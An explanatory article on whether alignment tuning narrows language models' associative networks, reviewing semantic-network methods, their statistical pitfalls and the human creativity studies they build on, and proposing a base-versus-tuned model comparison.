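# Do aligned language models have narrower associative networks than base models?

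## Associations, creativity and the training of language models

A semantic network is a graph whose nodes are words or concepts and whose edges are associations between them. Psychologists build these networks from the words people produce in simple tasks, and many report that creative people's networks have shorter paths between words and fewer separate clusters. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same tasks, so researchers can build networks from their answers too. Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This second phase is often called alignment. There is good evidence that alignment makes a model's answers more alike. Whether it also narrows the model's associations, in the sense that matters to psychologists of creativity,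 is a separate and harder question.

### Steep and flat associations

The idea that creativity depends on the shape of a person's associations comes from the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick. *The associative basis of the creative process* (1962) describes creative thinking as combining ideas in new ways that meet some requirement or are useful. The more remote the ideas are from one another, the more creative the result. A person can only combine remote ideas that come to mind, and Mednick thought people differ in this respect. Each word brings other words to mind, which can be ranked from the strongest association to the weakest. In some people this ranking is steep, with a few common responses taking nearly all the strength, while in others it is flat, with the strength spread over many responses.

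Mednick's own illustration used the word "table". Suppose an experimenter could ask two people for their first response to it again and again, wiping their memory of the question each time. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| First response to "table" | Steep associations | Flat associations |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 80% | 25% |
| leg | 8% | 20% |
| food | 5% | 20% |
| wood | 3% | 15% |
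| cloth | 2% | 10% |
| chess | 2% | 10% |

Both people know the same six words and rank them in much the same order, but the first person's probabilities fall more steeply from the most likely word to the least likely. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible responses. It is 1.1 bits for the first person and 2.5 bits for the second, close to the 2.6 bits of six equally likely responses. The first person says "chess" once in fifty tries, and the second says it once in ten.

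Mednick therefore predicted that someone with flat associations would start slowly, because they have no dominant response, but would keep going for longer and end with more words and rarer ones. Mednick also devised the Remote Associates Test, which gives three unrelated words, such as "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. The answer here is "cheese", but a person who cannot get past the association between "rat" and "mouse" will not find it.

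Experimenters cannot wipe a person's memory between trials, so they usually estimate the strength of an association from a group. Benedek and Neubauer (2013), in *Revisiting Mednick's Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*, gave 150 students a minute to write down everything that "street" brought to mind. About 73% wrote "car", 67% "traffic light" and 21% "sidewalk", the tenth most common response. The shares add up to more than 100% because each student wrote many words. A slope measured this way describes the group, and it can look flat simply because the members have different fixed habits. The thought experiment can be carried out with a language model, because one can ask the same model the same question a thousand times with no memory carried over. Comparing one model with a hundred people therefore means comparing repeated answers from one source with single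 answers from many.

### Two tasks that feed a network

In a verbal fluency task, a person lists as many members of a category as possible, usually animals, in one minute or sometimes three. *Does GPT-5 dream of (il)literate minds?* (Cınar, Robinson and Gedik, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 with literate Turkish adults, who listed 25 animals a minute on average. In a free association task, a person gives the first word or words that a cue brings to mind. The Small World of Words, a large English collection, holds responses from 88,722 people to some 12,000 cues (Beaty, Kenett and colleagues, *Semantic memory and creativity*, 2022). About a hundred people gave three words each for every cue, according to *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), which gave the same task to language models.

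Researchers can turn words into a graph in several ways. With fluency lists, the simplest is to join words that people say one after the other, so the list "dog, wolf, bear" links dog to wolf and wolf to bear. With free associations, they can join each cue to its responses, or join two cues that prompt similar responses, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which both prompt "hospital". Kenett, Anaki and Faust (2014), in *Investigating the structure of semantic networks in low and high creative persons*, used 96 cues and joined those with similar responses.

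Three measures describe the graph. The average shortest path length (ASPL) is the mean number of edges on the shortest route between two nodes; in the list above, dog and bear are two edges apart. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes. Modularity measures how strongly the network divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

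Steepness describes the associations to a single word, whereas a network describes where a chain of associations can lead. Kenett and colleagues connect the two by supposing that people with flat associations have more links in memory, and so shorter routes between distant ideas. If so, long paths and high modularity are signs of a rigid memory. The human evidence is divided. In *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*, Patel, MacPherson and Hoffman (2025) cite several network studies that support Mednick, but also a direct test by Benedek and Neubauer that found equally steep associations in more and less creative students.

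### How a base model becomes a tuned one

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The six open models studied in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) have vocabularies of about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens.

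Temperature is a setting of the sampling procedure. At temperature *T*, the procedure raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and at 0 the procedure always picks the most probable token. If a model's probabilities are those in the steep column of the table, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of "chair" from 80% to 98%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 48% and nearly doubles the entropy, to 2.2 bits. Changing the temperature doesn't teach the model new associations or alter the order of the six words. A high temperature also raises the probability of the thousands of tokens that make no sense after "table", which is why sampling at high temperatures produces gibberish.

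A base model continues text, so when given the line "Name as many animals as you can", it may write a list, but it may equally write the next question of an imaginary school test. The Olmo 3 model family is a convenient example of how developers address this, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a copy of the model after every training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes these stages. The base model learned from about six trillion tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained it to imitate example answers to instructions. For the branch of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, this stage used some 2.3 million examples, written by only two other language models.

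The next stage is preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement by a person or a model of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from that model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Olmo 3 used DPO, with roughly 200,000 pairs in the reasoning branch. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or short programs, a checker tests the results, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass.

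A tuned model is one that has gone through SFT, preference tuning or both. A matched pair is two versions of one model that differ only in the training under study, which lets researchers attribute differences between them to that training.

### Three meanings of "narrower"

In creativity studies, a semantic network is called narrower when its paths are longer and it divides into more separate groups, because longer paths are thought to make distant ideas harder to reach. Responses to a cue are narrower when they are steeper. A model's output is narrower when across-sample variety is low, meaning that repeated answers to the same prompt resemble one another.

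Across-sample variety, the difference between separate answers to the same prompt, is easy to confuse with within-list variety, the difference between the items of a single answer. Suppose a hundred users, each in a new conversation, ask a model for fifty animals and all get the same list in the same order. If the list includes animals as different as the aardvark, the octopus and the termite, within-list variety is high even though there is no across-sample variety. Each user has a good list and no way to notice that the others got the same one.

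The same example shows how loosely network measures are tied to this. If a researcher links neighbouring words in those hundred identical lists, the network is a single chain of fifty nodes, with an ASPL of 17 and no clustering. If the model instead listed the same fifty animals in a new random order for each user, nearly every pair would be adjacent in at least one list, and the ASPL would drop to just over 1. Researchers would usually interpret the first network as extremely rigid and the second as extremely flexible, although the model names the same animals in both cases.

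To get variety, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, started each of their models' animal lists with the first word of a person's list. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had chat models play people of thirty different occupations before listing animals, partly to reduce repetition between lists. Both methods are sensible, but some of the variety in the lists then comes from the prompts, so a network built on them would reflect both the model and the prompts.

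When the answer is one word, steepness and low variety across samples are nearly the same thing. A model that gives "chair" 80% of the time is both steep and repetitive. The two can differ more as answers grow longer, because a model can change its wording and keep its idea. Karouzos and colleagues observed this in Olmo 3 by drawing sixteen answers to each prompt and calculating how many truly different answers the sixteen amounted to. The number fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 at the end of tuning, while the variety of the wording held steady or rose.

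### The comparison nobody has published

Most of the evidence that tuning narrows a model concerns variety across samples. Besides the Olmo 3 results, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports on ten answers to each of 300 prompts from four successive stages of an older model, OLMo-2-7B. Variety fell at every stage. Such comparisons are between stages of the same model, so the training probably explains the change.

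The network studies instead compare finished chat models with people. Cınar and colleagues found longer paths and higher modularity in ChatGPT-5's lists than in those of literate adults. *Lexical organization in humans and large language models* reports the same two differences between ChatGPT 5.2 and Spanish speakers. It also finds that the model's vocabulary converged far more than theirs, so a narrower network and more uniform answers appear together in one study. Neither result shows that tuning caused these differences. A chat model also differs from a person in many ways that were already true of its base model, such as having learned from text alone and having no body or childhood, so the base model's network may have long paths as well.

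Settling that would require building the network for both a base model and its own tuned version. As of early December 2026, no such study of fluency or free association networks appears to have been published. Hu's study comes nearest, but its networks link tokens with similar internal representations, not words that a model produced in response to a prompt. Hu compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained further on another model's reasoning, and the network barely changed. This result probably has no bearing on association, because at least 99 of the 100 best-connected tokens in every model contained no letters or digits, and tokens that followed one another in the models' writing were seldom neighbours in the network. The retrained version's writing was less repetitive than the base model's. In a run of 2,048 tokens, it used 311 different tokens, while the base model fell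 into a loop and used 45. However, Hu's procedure always took the most probable token, which makes loops more likely.

The missing experiment could use an existing task and existing models. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, ran the animal task a hundred times on five open, instruction-tuned models, all of which have public base versions. However, it is difficult to get a base model to do the task. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had models list properties of words. With one worked example, more than half of the base models' outputs did not contain four usable properties. More examples helped, but they also influenced the answers. When the added examples favoured one kind of property, the base models' answers shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, and the tuned models' by 3 or 4. An experimenter who showed a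 base model sample lists of animals would face the same problem, and would need to vary the samples to learn how much of the network came from them.

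## How word lists become a network, and what can distort it

That experiment requires turning thousands of lists into graphs, and several of the usual steps can by themselves lengthen paths or create clusters. Many studies of fluency lists follow the procedure in *Semantic Network Analysis (SemNA)* (Christensen and Kenett, 2021), a tutorial with free software. Researchers clean the lists, record which respondent gave which word, calculate how often words turn up in the same lists, keep the strongest links and measure the graph.

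### From lists to similarities

The tutorial's example data come from 516 people who typed the names of animals for one minute. Cleaning the data means correcting the spelling, deleting repeated words and wrong answers, and merging different names for one animal, so that "water bear" and "moss piglet" both become "tardigrade". This takes judgement, and laboratories have no common standard for it. Christensen and Kenett give "tasselled wobbegong" as an example of an inappropriate answer, although it is a shark, and a researcher who deletes strange-looking animals may be deleting the associations that the study is about. With language models, the researcher also has to decide how much of the output counts as a list, because a base model may name eight animals and then drift into a story, or write "dog" forty times.

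The cleaned lists go into a table with a row for each respondent and a column for each word. A cell holds 1 if the respondent gave the word and 0 if not, so the order of the words is lost. The example data fill 367 columns. To compare two groups, researchers usually keep only the words that at least two people in each group gave. The groups in the example are people who score low and people who score high on openness to experience, a personality trait. *Package 'SemNeT'* (Christensen and Kenett, 2026), the manual for the SemNeT software, lists a 160-word network for each group.

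The next step is to calculate how similar each pair of columns is. The usual measure is the cosine:

cosine = s / √(a × b)

Here *a* is the number of lists that contain the first word, *b* is the number that contain the second, and *s* is the number that contain both. If "otter" and "beaver" each occur in three lists and share two of them, their cosine is 2 / √(3 × 3), or 0.67. The cosine ranges from 0 for words that never share a list to 1 for words that occur in exactly the same lists.

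The cosine also rises with the popularity of the words. Suppose each of a hundred people has an 80% chance of naming "dog" and, independently, an 80% chance of naming "cat". About 64 lists will contain both words, which gives a cosine of 0.8. This is higher than the cosine for "otter" and "beaver", even though naming "dog" or "cat" makes nobody more likely to name the other. Pearson's correlation, the main alternative, adjusts for popularity. It is 0 for "dog" and "cat" and, among a hundred lists, 0.66 for "otter" and "beaver". Christensen and Kenett recommend both measures and chose the cosine for these data because it is never negative.

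### Choosing the edges

Most pairs of common animals share at least one list, so a graph with an edge for every positive cosine would be nearly complete. Researchers therefore filter the edges, today most often with the triangulated maximally filtered graph (TMFG). *Network Filtering for Big Data* (Massara, Di Matteo and Aste, 2015) introduced this method for large data sets of any kind. It starts with the four words that have the strongest associations overall and links them all to one another, which takes six edges. It then links each remaining word to all three words in an existing triangle, choosing the triangle for which the three cosines have the highest sum. Each added word brings three edges, so a graph of *n* words has 6 + 3(*n* − 4) = 3*n* − 6 edges.

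For example, suppose the first four words are "dog", "cat", "cow" and "horse", and "shark" has cosines of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 with them. "Shark" joins the triangle of "dog", "cat" and "cow". The graph then has nine of the ten possible edges, missing only the one between "shark" and "horse".

A graph built this way is planar, meaning one can draw it on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. *Information Filtering Networks* (2025) explains that this is because each new word sits inside a triangle and divides it into three smaller ones. A planar graph with *n* nodes can have at most 3*n* − 6 edges, and *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) points out that it cannot contain five nodes that all link to one another. Planarity is a convenient way to limit the number of edges and implies nothing about how memory works.

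The filter fixes the number of edges, so two networks with the same words have the same density, and any data will produce a complete-looking network. The SemNeT software can simulate lists in which every word appears independently of the others. A network built from these lists still has 3*n* − 6 edges, but Christensen and Kenett warn in the manual that it "describes noise".

### Measuring the graph

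Most studies ignore the strength of the remaining edges when they calculate the three main measures. The formula for the average shortest path length is:

ASPL = 2 Σ *d*(*i*, *j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

The sum counts each pair once, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of edges on the shortest route between nodes *i* and *j*. A chain of four nodes has three pairs at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. The six distances add up to 10, so the ASPL is 1.67. Joining the ends of the chain to make a ring reduces the distance between them from 3 to 1 and the ASPL to 1.33.

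This formula misleads when a graph splits into separate pieces, because no path connects words in different pieces and programs often leave those pairs out. Cutting the middle edge of the four-node chain then lowers the ASPL from 1.67 to 1, even though the words are less connected. The harmonic version, an option in SemNeT, averages 1/*d* instead, counting unreachable pairs as 0, and inverts the result. By that measure, the cut raises the path length from 1.38 to 3. A TMFG network normally stays in one piece, so the problem mainly affects networks built in other ways.

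The clustering coefficient of a node with *k* neighbours, among which there are *e* edges, is

C = 2*e* / (*k*(*k* − 1))

and the coefficient of the network is the average over its nodes. Modularity depends on how one divides the nodes into groups. For a given division,

Q = Σ [ *l*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, *m* is the number of edges in the whole graph, *l* is the number inside the group, and *d* is the total number of neighbours that the group's nodes have. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share one would expect there if edges fell at random between nodes with the same numbers of neighbours. A program, usually the Louvain algorithm, searches for the division with the highest Q. The search involves chance, so two runs on the same graph can give slightly different values.

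| Graph | ASPL | Clustering | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four nodes | 1.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Ring of four nodes | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of four with one diagonal | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Four nodes, all linked | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two triangles joined by one edge | 1.80 | 0.78 | 0.36 |

The TMFG filter determines much of a network's clustering regardless of the data. When a word joins the graph, its three neighbours are already linked to one another, so its clustering coefficient is 1. Each later word that attaches to it adds one neighbour and two edges among the neighbours. A word with *k* neighbours therefore has 2*k* − 3 edges among them, and its coefficient depends only on *k*. The coefficient is 1 for three neighbours, 0.6 for six and 0.38 for ten. Since words have just under six neighbours on average, the clustering of a full TMFG network cannot fall below 0.6. A difference in clustering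 between two such networks reflects only how unevenly the edges are spread over the words.

This makes some published figures hard to compare. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) used the filter on lists from the chat model GPT-4o and two groups of students, and found average clustering coefficients between 0.705 and 0.715 for all three. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (Qiu, Brisebois and Sun, 2025) used the same filter and reports 0.42 for lists from people and 0.37 for lists from the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Values that low require either a different version of the coefficient, such as the global one, in which words with many neighbours count for more, or a network that lost edges because their cosine was zero.

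Percolation analysis does use the strength of the edges. Domanti and colleagues raised a threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, removed all edges weaker than the threshold at each step, and recorded the size S of the largest group of words that still hung together. The summary measure is the area under the resulting curve:

percolation integral = Σ S(*t*) × 0.01

In a chain of four words whose edges have strengths of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, all four words stay connected until the threshold passes 0.3. The largest group then has two words until the threshold passes 0.8, after which every word is alone. The area is 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2, or 2.4. Psychologists interpret a large area as a sign of a flexible memory, because the network holds together as its weaker edges disappear.

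### What vocabulary and repetition do to the measures

A word in a TMFG network has just under six neighbours on average, whether the vocabulary has 50 words or 500, so routes across the network tend to get longer as the vocabulary grows. The share of possible word pairs joined by an edge is 6(*n* − 2) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), which is 12% for 50 words, 6% for 100 and 3% for 200. A group with a rich vocabulary can therefore appear to have a more rigid memory than a group that names only a small set of animals.

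Researchers therefore match the node sets, but matching discards words. Qiu and colleagues asked for words beginning with F. The 106 people in their data gave 476 different words, while 106 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 226, and the two networks could contain only the 197 words that both had produced. Matching removed 279 of the human words and 29 of the model's. If tuning makes a model drop its rarer words, a comparison restricted to shared words will leave those words out.

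Longer lists also raise the cosine between words. If every respondent names 20 animals at random from a pool of 100, the average cosine between two words is about 0.2, and if everyone names 40 it is about 0.4. People stop after a minute, but a time limit doesn't stop a model. Domanti and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same limit as their students and had no way to enforce it. Qiu and colleagues told each model how many words to produce, but 12 of their 45 model configurations still missed the target by more than a tenth of the human average. GPT-4 Turbo was off by 57 words per list. The number of lists can also differ. Domanti and colleagues collected 81 lists from the model for each task, but split their 81 students into two groups of about forty.

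Repetition can make a network misleading. If a model gives the same fifty animals in every conversation, every word occurs in every list, so every cosine is 1. Before filtering, the network is complete and has an ASPL of 1, the lowest possible. Pearson's correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it is undefined for a word that appears in every list. The filter must then keep 144 of the 1,225 edges when all are equally strong, so the paths and groups that remain depend on how the program breaks ties, possibly just by the order of the columns. In percolation, the network stays whole until the very end because every edge has a strength of 1, so the model appears to have the most flexible memory possible even though it repeats itself completely.

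Real models are less extreme, but they still have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a model names the same thirty animals in every list and fills the remaining places from a larger pool. An animal that appears in a quarter of the lists has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the thirty regulars, because it appears in a quarter of their lists and they appear in all of its lists. If the model draws the optional animals independently, two that each appear in a quarter of the lists have a cosine of only about 0.25. The filter will therefore attach an optional animal such as "octopus" to a regular rather than to another optional animal, but the choice of regular, which may be "horse", is arbitrary because all the regulars are equally similar to it.

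### A thousand runs are not a thousand respondents

A group's lists normally yield one network and so one ASPL. To judge whether a difference between two groups could be due to chance, many researchers have used a bootstrap, which recalculates the measure on many random parts of the data. Typically they draw half the words at random, build a network from them, and repeat this a thousand times for each group. They then compare the two sets of a thousand values with a t-test, as though each value came from a separate participant.

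The spread of the thousand values already estimates the uncertainty of the measure. A t-test divides that spread by the square root of the number of runs, about 32 for a thousand runs, which makes the test statistic about 32 times too large. Running the program 4,000 times instead of 1,000 would double the statistic without any new word lists. Tu, Chodorow, Brooks, Ezrina and Valian found the error, and the release notes of SemNeT (2026) record the correction on 14 October 2026, with advice to recompute any results. Christensen and Kenett now call the old tests "statistically invalid" in the manual.

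The correction is large enough to change conclusions. Domanti and colleagues found an ASPL of 3.43 for their less creative students and 3.33 for the more creative ones, with a t-statistic of 9.4, which would normally rule out chance. Dividing that statistic by 32 reduces it to 0.3. The t-statistic for their largest difference in path length, between GPT-4o and the more creative students, falls from 57 to 1.8, just short of the conventional threshold of about 2. For the differences that Qiu and colleagues found between people and Claude, the t-statistics fall to 0.6 for clustering and 0.4 for path length. These figures are rough, because drawing half of the words reveals little about what a new sample of people would have done, and SemNeT no longer gives any p-value for such runs. A published result may still be correct, but its p-value doesn't support it. Any study of creative people that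 used the old test has the same problem.

A permutation test avoids the error. It pools the lists of both groups, randomly reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes, builds a network for each group and records the difference between the networks. After repeating this a thousand times, the p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the real one. Christensen and Kenett advise reporting this test together with a bootstrap that resamples respondents instead of words. They also note a limit that is important for models: a significant result shows that the groups respond differently, but they may differ only in vocabulary or list length, not in network structure.

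Even with a correct test, lists from people and lists from one model sample different things. A hundred students bring a hundred life histories, so their network partly maps differences between people. Some of its links exist because divers name fish and farmers name livestock. A hundred lists from one model differ only through random sampling, and collecting more would only describe that model more precisely. Giving the model roles to play doesn't solve this. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, Haim, Haim and colleagues (2026) had one small model answer, as a baseline, in personas based on their human participants' age, nationality, studies and family background. The networks of the "creative" and "uncreative" personas were almost identical, while those of the real groups differed. Pooling different models adds limited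 variety, since Qiu and colleagues found that any two of their 21 models shared, on average, about three-quarters of the words in the smaller of the two vocabularies.

A fairer comparison between a person and a model would use a network for each person. Ovando-Tellez, Benedek and colleagues (2022), in *An investigation of the cognitive and neural correlates of semantic memory search*, built such networks by asking people to rate how closely pairs of words were related and using the ratings as edge strengths. Researchers could ask a model the same questions, and the resulting network would not depend on the model varying its answers. But rating a pair of words is a different task from thinking of the second word when given the first, and the number of pairs grows quickly (50 words make 1,225 pairs).

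### Networks from the order of the words

The methods so far ignore the order of words in a list. Others use it, on the assumption that neighbouring words come to mind because of each other. The simplest, which psychologists call the naive random walk, joins each word to the next. The community network method of Goñi and colleagues counts pairs of words within a window of two places and keeps a link only if the pair appears more often than chance would predict. Christensen and Kenett illustrate the window with the list "cat, fish, dog, aardvark, hippopotamus, tardigrade". "Cat" and "dog" count as a pair because they are two places apart, but "dog" and "tardigrade" are three places apart and do not count. The naive random walk takes five pairs from this list, the window of two takes nine, and the co-occurrence table takes all fifteen.

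The methods therefore respond to different habits. If two models list the same fifty animals every time, one in a fixed order and the other shuffled, their co-occurrence tables are the same, but their networks of neighbouring words are at opposite extremes. If a model chooses different animals each time but always lists them alphabetically, an order-based network repeatedly links "aardvark" to "alligator" because of their spelling. The alphabetical order does not affect the co-occurrence table.

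Order-based networks have no fixed number of edges, so two groups can differ in density as well as in structure. The community network method also discards words outside the largest connected piece, and those words tend to be rare. Older studies that used the SemNeT software may also be affected by two errors. According to its release notes, until October 2026 the setting that controls the strictness of the community network's test against chance had no effect, and the naive random walk counted every neighbouring pair twice.

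Neither kind of network shows memory directly, because the lists also depend on how a person searches memory. ASPL values for two models are not on the same scale if they come from different methods, word sets or numbers of lists. A result is more trustworthy if it appears in both a co-occurrence network and an order-based one.

### A direct test of tuning

These problems are manageable when comparing versions of one model. The versions don't differ in body, childhood or culture, and the experimenter can collect as many lists as the analysis needs, at whatever length it needs. A researcher could also build a network for each training stage of a model such as Olmo 3, which has public copies from every stage.

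All versions should get the same prompt, written as a text to continue, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. The text could show two or three complete lists from other categories, such as tools and fruits, and then begin a list of animals. These examples would show the format without suggesting any links between animals, though the experimenter should still vary them. Tuned models normally receive messages in a special chat format and may behave differently without it. The experimenter should therefore also run them in that format and keep those results separate, so that an effect of the format isn't mistaken for an effect of the training.

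Each version might produce 500 lists, each cut after the twentieth valid animal. The study should also report how many lists fall short of twenty, because a base model will fall short more often and its successful lists may not be typical. One set of networks would use only words that every version produced at least twice. Counting the words this excludes for each version would show how much of the vocabulary disappeared at each stage.

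Tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities much as lowering the temperature does, so a test at a single temperature can't separate the two effects. The experimenter should run every version at several temperatures, say from 0.6 to 1.4, and also compare versions at settings where they are equally unpredictable. To find those settings, the experimenter can give every version the same unfinished lists and adjust the temperatures until the average entropy of the next animal is the same. If the difference between the networks disappears at those settings, tuning has mostly made the model more repetitive, but if it remains, tuning has changed which animals lead to which.

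The networks also need a random baseline. The usual one is an Erdős–Rényi graph, which has the same number of words and edges but places the edges at random. It is a very weak baseline for a filtered network, because the filter alone guarantees high clustering. Qiu and colleagues got z-scores in the thousands against it for both people and Claude. SemNeT also offers a stricter test, using random graphs in which every word keeps its number of neighbours. It would be stricter still to shuffle the table itself, keeping every word's popularity and every list's length, and then apply the same filter. A difference between versions can count as structure only if it exceeds the difference between their shuffled tables. Shuffling also reveals ties. If every animal appears in all the lists or in none, shuffling changes nothing, which shows that the co-occurrence network contains no information.

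A permutation test on the lists can then show whether two versions of one model differ. Showing that tuning in general has this effect requires several model families, because each family counts as one observation, however many lists it produces. If tuning had no consistent effect, five families would all change in a predicted direction about 3% of the time, so five would be a reasonable minimum.

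The researcher should fix the predictions, the main method and the main temperature before collecting any lists, because the choices above could otherwise produce almost any answer. If tuning narrows associations in the sense creativity researchers intend, the networks should have longer paths and higher modularity after tuning. These increases should exceed the shuffled baseline and appear at equal entropy in both kinds of network. A smaller vocabulary and more similar lists, without either change, would show only a loss of variety. Shorter paths after tuning would count against the hypothesis.

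## Whether creative people have different networks

Tuning is predicted to lengthen paths and raise modularity because studies found longer paths and higher modularity in the networks of less creative people. If that finding is weak, a change in a model's network would still describe its output, but it would give little reason to say the model had become less creative.

### The 2014 comparison

Much of this research builds on the 2014 study by Kenett and colleagues, who tested 139 Hebrew speakers with an average age of 23. The participants took the Remote Associates Test and a set of divergent thinking tasks, which ask for many different ideas, such as unusual uses for an object. The researchers then used a decision tree, which repeatedly splits a sample at the most predictive cut-off scores, to predict people's Remote Associates scores from their divergent thinking scores. People in the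 branches with the lowest predictions formed the less creative group, and people in the branches with the highest formed the more creative one. Some did not finish the next task, and the researchers removed four more to balance intelligence between the groups, which left 33 people in each.

Each person then spent a minute on each of 96 cue words, writing down everything the word brought to mind. The cues were common, concrete words, four from each of 24 categories such as fruits and trees. The researchers linked cues that prompted similar responses and applied a filter that, like the TMFG, produces a planar graph. Both networks had about 282 edges.

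The average shortest path length was 4.6 in the less creative group's network and 3.93 in the more creative group's. The two most distant words were 12 steps apart in the first network and 8 in the second. Modularity was 0.62 in the first and 0.58 in the second. Clustering was nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.66, although the researchers had expected it to be clearly higher in the more creative group.

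The seemingly large difference in path length almost vanished when the researchers rebuilt the networks from random halves of the 96 words. The average path lengths were then 3.19 and 3.16, about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Small networks have short paths, which may hide part of a real difference. But the study's p-values come from an invalid t-test on a thousand such runs, and no valid test shows that the difference between the full networks was more than chance.

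The more creative group also wrote more, about thirteen responses per cue against ten. To see whether this explained the result, the researchers repeated the analysis with only each person's first ten responses to each cue. The less creative group still had longer paths, but its modularity was now lower than the more creative group's rather than higher. Kenett and colleagues had proposed high modularity as the network equivalent of steep associations, so this part of their argument depends on how many responses people write.

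The grouping is also open to question. Of the 46 people in the tree's "creative" branches, 23 had produced fewer ideas than the tree's main cut-off and had low quality scores on the verbal tasks. They counted as creative because people in this sample with similar scores did well on the Remote Associates Test. That test measures how well people find associations, so a difference in associations between high and low scorers may be weak evidence about creativity in general. Benedek and Neubauer made the same objection to earlier research that relied on the test. The grouping does have some support, because the more creative group understood unfamiliar metaphors faster, and the tree had not used that measure.

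### Later comparisons of groups

Two later studies used different people and different tasks. Rastelli, Greco and Finocchiaro (2020), in *Revealing the Role of Divergent Thinking and Fluid Intelligence*, asked 58 Italian ten-year-olds to write down animals for a minute. They split the children into two groups at the median score for thinking of uses for a brick. Campidelli, Domanti and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity, the fountain of youth*, tested 81 students and 77 people with an average age of 78. Participants listed animals, then fruits and vegetables, and gave associations to "notebook" and "building". They also suggested uses for a shoe and a fork. A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of these uses, and the researchers split each age group at the median score.

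| Comparison | ASPL, less creative | ASPL, more creative | Modularity, less creative | Modularity, more creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenett and colleagues, young adults | 4.60 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Rastelli and colleagues, children | 2.36 | 2.13 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Campidelli and colleagues, students | 3.06 | 2.83 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Campidelli and colleagues, older adults | 3.67 | 3.02 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

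All four comparisons point the same way, which is some evidence for the claim, but none has a valid significance test. Campidelli and colleagues report t-statistics for path length of 21 for the students and 39 for the older adults, which fall to 0.7 and 1.2 when corrected for the thousand runs. Their modularity results also depend on the analysis. The less creative students had the highest modularity in the full networks, but the less creative older adults had the highest in networks built from half the words.

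The children's study has a related problem. The two groups named 129 different animals, but their networks contain only the 31 that at least two children in each group named. The researchers rebuilt these networks with between 50% and 90% of the words. The effect size for path length grew from 0.41 to 2.35 as they kept more words, which they took as a sign that the difference was robust. But runs that keep 90% of 31 words are nearly identical to one another, so they vary little and even a small difference between the groups produces a large effect size.

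Percolation results agree with the path-length results. Kenett, Levy and colleagues, in *Flexibility of thought in high creative individuals represented by percolation analysis*, found that the more creative people's network held together better as links were removed. Campidelli and colleagues found the same among students, with percolation integrals of about 64 for the more creative group and 60 for the less creative one, and among older adults, with about 60 and 51. But a network can also hold together because the members of a group give the same words.

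The study measured everyone only once, so two explanations of the older adults' results are equally possible. Creativity may keep memory flexible in old age, or people whose memory has aged well may find it easier to think of original uses for a fork.

### One network per person

Mednick's theory is about individuals, so networks built for each person test it better than networks built for groups. A 2017 study by Benedek and colleagues built individual networks from ratings of how closely words are related. Rastelli and colleagues describe the study as a partial replication of the group results. Lange, Hopman and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence against a relation between bilingualism and creativity*, are more critical, pointing out that the 2017 study tried three ways of deciding which links to keep and only one reproduced the earlier finding.

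In their own study, Lange and colleagues estimated a network for each of 92 students at an American university. The students thought of alternative uses for six everyday objects and listed animals for three minutes on three occasions, naming about 40 each time. The software searched for the network most likely to have produced each student's three lists. It modeled recall as moving at random from one animal to a linked one, skipping animals already named. Pairs of animals that appeared in published free association norms were given a higher starting probability of being linked.

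The network measures had little or no correlation with creativity. In the table, a Bayes factor of 4.7 means the data are 4.7 times as probable if there is no correlation as under the alternative, which is either a correlation in any direction or one in the direction that earlier studies had reported.

| Measure | Correlation with creativity | Bayes factor against any correlation | Bayes factor against the predicted direction |
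|---|---|---|---|
| ASPL | 0.11 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Clustering | 0.004 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Modularity | 0.12 | 4.0 | 15.7 |

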